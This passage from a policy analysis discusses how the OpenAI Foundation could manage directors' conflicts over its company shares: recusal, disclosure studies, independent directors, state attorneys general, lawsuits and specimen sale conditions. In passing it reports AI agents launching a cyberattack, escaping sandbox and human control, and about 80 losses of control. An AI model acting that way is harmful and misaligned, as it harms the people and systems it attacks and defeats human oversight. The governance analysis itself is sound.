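The Foundation and the company might, for example, swap the warrant for shares or agree on the staff that the company must provide to the Foundation for free. The nine directors who sit on both boards would then be acting for both sides, as the two shared directors were in *Weinberger*. Kolter and Christiano could form the required committee for the Foundation and hire their own lawyer and banker.

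The company has a worse problem. All nine of its directors also sit on the Foundation's board, so it cannot form a committee of even two directors with no link to the Foundation. It would have to appoint new directors with no role at the Foundation, ask its other shareholders to approve the contract, or be ready to prove in court that the terms were fair. Because the warrant may be worth $26.8 billion, investors would probably insist on new directors or a vote.

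### Does removing conflicted people change the result?

The closest evidence comes from the expert panels that advise the Food and Drug Administration on new drugs. Peter Lurie and colleagues reported on 221 panel meetings in *JAMA* in 2006. Members often disclosed conflicts but withdrew only about 1 percent of the time. Excluding conflicted members' votes would have made the results less favourable to the drugs in most cases, but it would not have reversed any majority.

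In 2014 Genevieve Pham-Kanter found that panel members with a financial interest only in the drug's maker had about one and a half times the usual odds of voting for the drug, while members who sat on an advisory board for that maker alone had about five times the usual odds. Companies may invite people who already like their products, so the seat may not have caused all the difference. Still, this is a reason to worry about directors' seats at the company as well as their investments.

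Conflicted members were usually a minority on the drug panels, which helps explain why removing them didn't change the majorities. At OpenAI, nine of the 11 Foundation directors and probably three of the safety committee's five members are conflicted, so removing them could change much more.

### The conflict that stays

If every conflicted director stepped aside, Kolter and Christiano would still be making decisions for a charity that loses money when the share price falls. A rule that disqualified every director whose institution owns the shares would disqualify the whole board.

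The Foundation can reduce this problem a little by not involving safety committee members in its spending. They don't need to approve grants, review the budget or meet the hospitals and researchers who expect a share of the $25 billion. They would still know that a halt might shrink the endowment, but they would not have promised that money to anyone. The board could easily add this change to the recusal rule.

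The rule also doesn't cover the company's managers and staff, who supply much of the safety committee's information. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is not a director of the Foundation, but he disclosed an OpenAI stake of nearly $30 billion, according to Khaleej Times. A 10 percent fall in the share price would cost him about $3 billion. If financial interests bias what managers tell the committee, even impartial directors may reach the wrong answer.

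### What the Foundation would lose

How much expertise the board loses depends on the decision. When the board decides on a halt, the two remaining directors are the ones who know most about machine learning. Kolter directs Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department, and Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. They would be without Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the National Security Agency, at a company whose worst known safety failure was a cyberattack by its own agents. Under the draft rule, they could still ask him questions before he left.

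In a share sale or a contract, they would lose the board's bankers and Seligman, a lawyer. The Foundation can hire those skills.

Time is harder to replace. Both men serve part-time, and Christiano also advises the US government's centre for testing AI models. The OpenAI Foundation announced that, in his government job, he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The government therefore loses his help in testing the models of OpenAI's rivals too.

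A panel of two also gives a lot of weight to each member's opinions. Christiano puts the risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three. An investor might reasonably object that recusal had replaced nine people who want the company to grow with one who fears disaster. But the Foundation appointed him to a safety committee knowing his views, and someone who thought the risk negligible would be an odd choice. Adding unconflicted directors would answer the objection better than bringing the conflicted ones back.

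OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". That is a reasonable concern, since an overseer who hears about plans late will oversee them badly. But Kolter and Christiano already have observer seats, which let them learn about the company's plans without voting on them.

### Disclosing instead of withdrawing

Boards often let a conflicted director declare the conflict and stay. An experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, published in 2005, suggests that this can backfire. Some participants guessed how much money was in a jar of coins after a brief look from a distance. Others, who had seen the jar up close, advised them. Advisers who earned more if the guesses were accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more if the guesses were high suggested about $20, or about $24 when they also had to disclose that incentive.

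The people guessing discounted the advice after the disclosure, but not by enough, and their guesses came out even higher. One explanation is that advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had given a warning.

In 2013, Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain reported experiments that found a second problem with disclosure. People trusted advice less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure fell when they could decide in private or change their minds later. A conflicted director's colleagues would face that pressure from someone they meet every month, which is a good reason for the director to leave before the discussion.

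Disclosure worked better when advisers could avoid the conflict. In experiments that Sah and Loewenstein published in 2014, advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict were more likely to refuse it if they would have to disclose it. Sah also found in 2019 that disclosure could reduce bias among advisers working under a strong norm of putting clients first.

Most of these experiments were short and involved strangers and small sums, so they are a rough guide to how directors behave. They suggest that publishing directors' personal holdings would be worthwhile, because a director who does not want to explain his Cerebras shares every year can sell them. Disclosing the Foundation's own stake is less useful, since no single director can sell it.

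### Stronger forms

#### A majority of Foundation-only directors

The quorum problem would disappear if most of the Foundation's directors had no seat on the company's board. The Foundation could take four of the nine directors who sit on both boards off the company's board, leaving six of its 11 directors with seats only at the Foundation. If it kept all nine on both boards, it would have to add eight new Foundation-only directors, bringing its board to 19.

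The first option is much better. Six directors would be a quorum by themselves, and section 144 would no longer require a special committee for contracts with the company. The Foundation could then fill the company's empty seats with people who have no role at the charity. The company would finally have directors who could bargain with the Foundation.

Such a majority has some legal precedent. California bars charities incorporated there from filling more than 49 percent of their board seats with people they pay for other work and those people's relatives. When Congress let foundations own whole businesses in 2018, it required that a majority of the foundation's directors have no seat at the company.

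Studies of ordinary companies give reason not to expect too much of independent directors. In 2002 Sanjai Bhagat and Bernard Black found no sign that large American companies with more independent boards performed better. In 2010 Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas found that outside directors helped when the business was easy to learn about and did harm when it was hard. An AI developer is hard to understand, so new directors would need technical staff and access to test results. However, these studies measured financial performance, so their findings may not apply to directors whose job is to oversee safety.

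The company's board currently decides which of its own members count as independent, and Not For Private Gain warned that it might interpret the standard too narrowly. The Foundation-only directors should make this decision for the Foundation's board.

#### Rules on equity and pay

The Foundation's directors could easily follow a ban on owning OpenAI shares, which should also cover hedges and private funds that hold the stock. A ban on every tie to OpenAI's business would be far more disruptive. Six of the 11 directors are on Not For Private Gain's list of people with commercial ties, so they would have to give up those ties or leave the board. A sensible compromise would apply the ban on all ties to the safety committee and let the other directors recuse themselves case by case.

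Before OpenAI goes public, the Foundation should insist that the company pay its directors a flat cash fee. Large American companies usually pay directors partly in stock, and if OpenAI did the same after listing, a routine pay decision could give nine Foundation directors a personal stake in the share price. The Foundation is in a strong position to insist, since it appoints the company's directors and can veto changes to the company's governance guidelines.

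#### A separately appointed safety committee

The nine directors with seats at the company can currently outvote the other two on who joins the safety committee. Outside bodies, such as scientific academies, could choose its members instead. Delaware law normally requires a committee that uses a board's powers to consist of directors, so those members would have to join the Foundation's board unless its certificate of incorporation allowed otherwise.

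Five outside appointees would be better than a recusal rule that reduces the present committee to two. A quorum of three could meet when somebody was ill or had a conflict, and no single member would have half the vote. The members would also not depend on the company's directors for reappointment. But a halt would still cost their charity money for as long as the charity kept its shares.

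## Who could impose these remedies, and who would enforce them?

The OpenAI Foundation's board could adopt almost every remedy discussed so far without approval from anyone outside OpenAI. It could vote for a sale timetable, hire an independent committee, write a recusal rule into its bylaws or give the ordinary shares to another charity. But unless the foundation had already sold the shares or given them away, a majority of the board could later reverse most of those decisions.

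### How the board could bind its successors

A board that wants its promise to last has to give someone else a say in any decision to break it. Delaware law offers several ways to do that.

| Form of the commitment | What it takes to undo it |
|---|---|
| Board resolution | A majority vote at any meeting |
| Bylaw | Usually a majority vote |
| Clause in the certificate of incorporation that needs, say, nine of 11 votes to change | Nine votes and a public filing |
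| Veto for another charity, which joins the Foundation as a member with that one right | The other charity's consent |
| Irrevocable trust that holds the shares for sale | A court order, or whatever exception the trust allows |
| Agreement with an attorney general | The attorney general's consent |
| Court judgment | A judge's permission |

The certificate clause is weaker than it looks, because nine is also the number of Foundation directors who sit on the company's board. Putting the shares in a trust is the strongest step the board could take alone, since later directors would no longer hold them. Directors can't completely give up their judgment, and a court might refuse to enforce a timetable that had become ruinous. A clause letting an independent trustee approve exceptions would help with that.

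The Foundation's board has the most bargaining power over the company before the stock-market listing, when the company may need the Foundation's approval to rewrite its charter. In return, the Foundation could ask for registration rights, a promise by the company to register the Foundation's shares for public sale on request. Without these rights, the Foundation might have to sell its shares in small quarterly amounts.

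### Attorneys general before a deal closes

The California Attorney General's memorandum bases the state's role on a statute usually called the Supervision Act. Neither that statute nor the Delaware attorney general's power to act for a charity's beneficiaries clearly allows either office to order a charity to sell its shares. Before the 2025 restructuring, the two offices' ability to delay a deal that investors were waiting for was more useful. SoftBank had reportedly reserved the right to cut its planned investment by $10 billion if the restructuring wasn't finished by the end of that year. The California office investigated and negotiated for a year and a half, according to its *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). During that time it could have asked for a sale timetable, and OpenAI would have had to weigh accepting it against facing a lawsuit.

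OpenAI might have resisted. When nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets, the company's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused them of seriously misunderstanding its charitable purpose and the law that governs it. But a company in a hurry will often agree to terms that a court would not have imposed.

A deputy general counsel of OpenAI's operating company signed the memorandum for the nonprofit. He had authority to do so, but his role shows a weakness in how the nonprofit negotiated. For any new agreement about its shares, the Foundation should have a lawyer who doesn't work for the company.

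### What the states can still do

California's memorandum has no expiry date, and neither side can end it alone. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach, so the state would have to persuade a judge to order OpenAI to comply. Such an order could enforce only the promises OpenAI made, none of which concern its investments.

The memorandum "expressly reserves all rights and waives none", so Bonta's office could still sue if the directors breached their duties. For the shares, the natural claim would be that the board had failed to decide within a reasonable time whether keeping them was prudent. A judge would be much more likely to order the board to make and record that decision than to order a sale. Bonta or Jennings could start by sending a letter asking for the decision in writing, which would take very little time or money.

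Delaware's attorney general could in theory go further by asking a court to revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses its powers. Using that sanction against a foundation would eliminate the body that oversees the lab.

California's right to advance notice gives it a second chance to bargain, but only over the listed changes. The 21-day notice period doesn't begin until the Foundation has supplied all the material facts. The state has no veto when the period ends, so it must sue or let the change go ahead.

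#### Would a listing reopen the agreement?

A listing does not itself require notice. Selling new shares to the public wouldn't count as a change of control as long as the Foundation still appointed the directors. But companies usually rewrite their charters when they list, and if the new charter materially weakened the Class N shares, the Foundation would have to notify California before consenting. Not For Private Gain proposed that the Foundation publish its written approval if any step in the listing required that approval.

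The other possible opening is in paragraph 22 of the memorandum. California agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had omitted no material facts and that no material change in its business had made its information outdated. The second condition probably stopped mattering when the deal closed, because it is hard to object to a completed transaction. The first is more durable, because closing the deal did not change whether OpenAI had withheld facts in 2025. In May 2026, EyesOnOpenAI (2026) asked Bonta to revisit the deal, citing evidence from Elon Musk's trial against OpenAI.

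Even if California proved that OpenAI had withheld something important, a court would be reluctant to undo the restructuring, because investors have since committed more than $130 billion in reliance on it. The realistic result would be new negotiations. A stock market listing would strengthen the state's bargaining position, though not its legal case, because the prospectus would have to describe serious lawsuits and the banks selling the shares would want them settled first.

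### What California's lawsuit asks for

The California Attorney General's suit of 16 November 2026 is about the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's safety claims, not the Foundation's governance. The complaint names the Foundation as the first defendant, ahead of the company, but its opening pages don't mention the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the memorandum or the Foundation's shares.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state seeks orders to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance, repayment of money obtained improperly, surrender of profits, and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 or so reported losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total about $400,000. If it instead counted every user who saw a misleading safety claim, a million such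 users would bring the total to $5 billion.

Financial penalties against the Foundation would be odd, since the state would take money from a charity whose beneficiaries it protects. Court orders could be more useful. For example, a judge might forbid certain tests unless the SSC had approved them.

The suit helps these remedies mainly by giving California something to trade. OpenAI wants to list in the first half of 2027, and a settlement can include terms that a judge would never order after a trial. A sale timetable has little to do with sandbox failures, but the state could argue that it is addressing the reasons for haste as well as the results. Bonta's office has not said it wants any such term.

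The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The memorandum already promised the state regular meetings and timely information. If the allegation is true, enforcing any new condition should depend as little as possible on what OpenAI chooses to disclose. Conditions on share sales suit this well because a trustee, an auditor or the firm that keeps the shareholder register can confirm the sales.

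Other states are also pressing OpenAI but have little say over the charity. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) described a joint investigation into matters such as advertising, user data and the treatment of minors. Eight states then sued on 14 October, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that many of the claims resembled those in earlier cases against Meta. A consumer settlement could cost the company a lot of money without changing what the Foundation owns.

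### Legislators and voters

State lawmakers could write rules for the Foundation without waiting for a transaction, but the efforts so far have gone badly. In 2025 Diane Papan, a member of California's Assembly, introduced AB 501, which would have blocked a conversion like the one OpenAI was then planning, but in April she replaced its text with provisions about aircraft liens.

On 1 December 2025 Poornima Ramarao filed a ballot initiative with backing from the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. According to Ballotpedia's *California Oversight of Nonprofit Scientific and Technological Research Organizations Initiative (2026)*, the initiative as first filed would have created a state board to supervise research charities with more than $1 billion in assets. The board could have reversed for-profit conversions made since the start of 2024. The initiative would also have created a "charitable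 encumbrance", requiring assets to serve their original charitable purpose even after the charity transferred them. The board, the attorney general or other plaintiffs with standing could have brought enforcement claims in court.

The proponent then amended the measure. The California Attorney General's official summary, *Regulates Certain Nonprofit Research Organizations and Associated For-Profit Entities* (2026), describes a Charitable Trust Oversight Board of seven appointed experts. The board would define each organisation's continuing charitable obligations, and advanced AI developers would need its approval for any major expansion of their capabilities. Nonprofits that control converted companies would have to appoint independent directors. The state expected the measure to cost millions to tens of millions of dollars a year, and possibly the low hundreds of millions, with fees and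 penalties on the regulated organisations covering most of it.

The summary doesn't mention selling shares. A board that could define charitable obligations might have required a sale, but OpenAI would surely have contested that. The rule on independent directors would have addressed overlapping roles more than the endowment.

The initiative needed 546,651 signatures, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026). Collecting them would cost about $8.2 million at the 2024 average of $15.08 per required signature (Ballotpedia, 2025). The campaign published an open letter asking Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other rich people to pay for it. The measure does not appear to have qualified for the November 2026 ballot. A separate proposal to create a commission that would license AI companies did not reach the ballot (Ballotpedia, *California Establish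 AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*).

A narrower bill might do better. SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, penalizes a developer for breaking the safety framework it has published. Lawmakers could similarly require any charity that controls an AI company and holds more than, say, $1 billion of its stock to publish a diversification schedule, and penalize the charity for departing from it. The charity would choose its own pace, within limits, so the state wouldn't need expertise in selling shares. OpenAI could still argue that Delaware law alone governs how the directors of a Delaware corporation manage its affairs.

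### Congress, the SEC and the exchanges

Congress has the broadest power over charities because it can tax them. It could extend the 20 percent limit on business holdings or the 5 percent payout rule to any public charity that controls a large company. The holdings limit is poorly suited to this purpose because it restricts voting power and could cause the Foundation to lose its Class N shares.

The payout rule is gentler but very slow. Suppose the Foundation held only OpenAI stock and sold 5 percent of its remaining shares each year to pay for grants. It would still have about 60 percent of its original shares after ten years and would need 52 years to sell 93 percent. If the share price rose by more than about 5.3 percent a year, the value of the remaining shares would never fall. Congress would do better to write a new rule that limits how much of a charity's wealth may be in a company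 it controls but exempts the shares that give it control, though nobody appears to have introduced one.

If OpenAI lists its shares, the SEC can make it disclose the Foundation's powers and stake, the directors' own shares and their dealings with the company. The SEC can also hold up an offering whose prospectus is misleading. It cannot reject a listing because the company's structure is unwise, order a shareholder to diversify or tell a charity's directors when to withdraw from a vote.

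In May 2026 Montana's attorney general and nine others asked the SEC to vet OpenAI's filings carefully because of chief executive Sam Altman's outside investments. According to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026), they feared that state pension funds would be "forced buyers" once pooled funds included the stock. Disclosure would also help a little to hold the Foundation to a sale timetable. If the prospectus announced that the Foundation would sell 1 percent of the company each quarter, its directors would have to explain any change to thousands of new shareholders.

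The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq normally require a majority of a listed company's directors to be independent, but they exempt a company if one holder has more than half the votes for directors. The Foundation's Class N shares give it such a majority, so OpenAI could probably use the exemption. The memorandum with California would still require the company's board to be mostly independent. The exchanges' rules cover the company's board, not the Foundation's.

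The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating. The *OpenAI Report Card* noted that the agency served OpenAI and Anthropic with formal demands for documents in October 2026. Its settlements with companies often last 20 years and require outside audits. But the agency generally has no authority over genuine charities, so it could bind the company much more easily than it could bind the Foundation.

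### Private lawsuits and the Musk verdict

Most members of the public can't sue to enforce a charity's purpose, even when that purpose is to benefit all of them. Courts leave enforcement mainly to attorneys general, so that charities don't have to answer to everyone with a complaint. Donors sometimes get further. Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, got a three-week trial in 2026 on claims that OpenAI and its leaders had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves.

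Fortune (2026) reported that the jury deliberated for two hours and decided Musk had missed a three-year deadline to sue OpenAI. The verdict was only advisory, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explained, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed his claims as untimely. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

The jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). They therefore didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, whether Microsoft had helped it do so, or whether Musk had acted improperly himself, as OpenAI argued in its defence. The verdict also didn't settle whether the states' agreements could cure an earlier breach. Musk's lead lawyer had denied that they could, calling them a "hastily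 arranged deal" in Bloomberg Government's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

OpenAI won at trial, but the verdict is not evidence that its structure is sound. Nor does it bind California or Delaware, which were not parties. California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, so a claim that came too late for Musk might not be too late for the state. The trial's main contribution to oversight was Zico Kolter's testimony about the SSC's delays.

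Private parties still have some legal options. Four groups, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX on 12 November 2026. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same unfair competition law as the state's suit, not on charity law. Under that law, private plaintiffs can seek court orders but not civil penalties, and they must first show that they lost money or property. The case concerns AI agents that escaped human control, so a win would not affect the Foundation's investments.

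California's attorney general can also let a private person sue in the state's name, under the office's supervision. This option would suit a well-funded group with a good case that the state lacks the staff to bring.

California lets a charity's directors sue over a breach of its charitable trust, and in 2023 the state's Supreme Court held that a director can continue such a suit after losing their seat on the board. If the other directors quietly dropped a sale timetable, a director such as Zico Kolter or Paul Christiano might be able to go to court, and the board couldn't end the case by voting that director out. Because the Foundation is a Delaware corporation, a judge might not apply the California rule to it.

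### A specimen set of conditions

No one has published draft terms that would insulate the Foundation from its shares, so the terms below are illustrative. California could seek them in a settlement of the November lawsuit, and a matching agreement in Delaware would keep the directors from facing conflicting instructions.

| Condition | What triggers the sanction | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| **Sale timetable.** The Foundation sells or gives away shares equal to 1% of the company each year before a listing and 1% each quarter from six months after it, until OpenAI stock is below 5% of the endowment. | It misses a target and doesn't catch up within 60 days. | The overdue shares pass to an outside trustee, who must sell them within a year. |
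| **Independent committee.** People with no ties to OpenAI or its large investors have sole power over sales. | The committee isn't working within 120 days, or a director interferes with a sale. | The court appoints a trust company to do the job. |
| **Recusal.** Foundation directors who sit on the company's board withdraw from contracts with the company and from decisions to halt a release. | A director votes despite a conflict. | The other directors decide again within 14 days, and any halt stays in force meanwhile. After a second breach, the director leaves the SSC. |
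| **Notice of equity deals.** Both states get 21 days' confidential notice of any pause in sales, loan against the shares, hedge, or private deal with the company or a large investor. | The Foundation gives no notice, or leaves out material facts. | A pause has no effect. After any other breach, private deals need the court's approval for two years. |
| **Public reporting.** A yearly report gives the shares sold, the fraction of the endowment still in OpenAI stock, each recusal, and the number of releases the SSC delayed. | The report is 30 days late or materially false. | An outside examiner writes and publishes it at the Foundation's expense. |

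At a constant share price, a Foundation that started with 22.3 percent of the company would need a little over five years of quarterly sales to get below 5 percent. The terms should also set a final date for the first large sale, so that the Foundation can't use the wait for the IRS ruling as an excuse to delay.

None of these sanctions is a fine, because a $1 billion fine would come out of money for patients and researchers, and the directors who broke the promise would lose nothing. Letting someone else decide when to sell the shares penalizes those directors, who generally dislike losing control, and gets the shares sold.

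The terms should take effect as a court judgment that both sides have agreed to. Under the present memorandum, the state would first have to prove a breach and then ask a judge for an order. With a judgment, the order already exists, so anyone who defies it risks punishment for contempt of court.

### Objections to giving states this role

State lawyers who know little about AI or about selling very large blocks of stock can hire people who do, as Delaware did in 2025. California's memorandum requires the Foundation to pay for experts, but only to review the changes on its notice list, so a new agreement would have to extend that requirement to share sales. The conditions above would also be easier for the state to check than the existing ones. It could find out in an afternoon whether the Foundation sold 1 percent of the company last quarter, but it may be unable to judge whether directors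 considered only the mission.

Political pressure is a more serious worry. Voters elect the attorneys general of both states, and a successor may lose interest in the agreement or want something different from OpenAI. California also has a financial interest. According to the memorandum's introduction, the company brings the state thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefit, and is expected to bring more tax revenue. An official who worried about that revenue might go easy on OpenAI for much the same reason the Foundation might. Involving Delaware reduces the risk because it has fewer OpenAI jobs to protect, although it earns a good deal from companies that choose to incorporate there.

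Officials might also use their power to steer a private company. An attorney general who could suspend the Foundation's sales at will could demand a new office or a friendlier chatbot in exchange for allowing them. This risk is a good reason for fixed targets, automatic sanctions and a judge who settles disputes. Conditions on the Foundation's investments are also less intrusive than most AI regulation, because they don't tell the company what to build or when to release it. The initiative would have involved officials far more deeply in OpenAI's business by requiring a state board to approve new capabilities.
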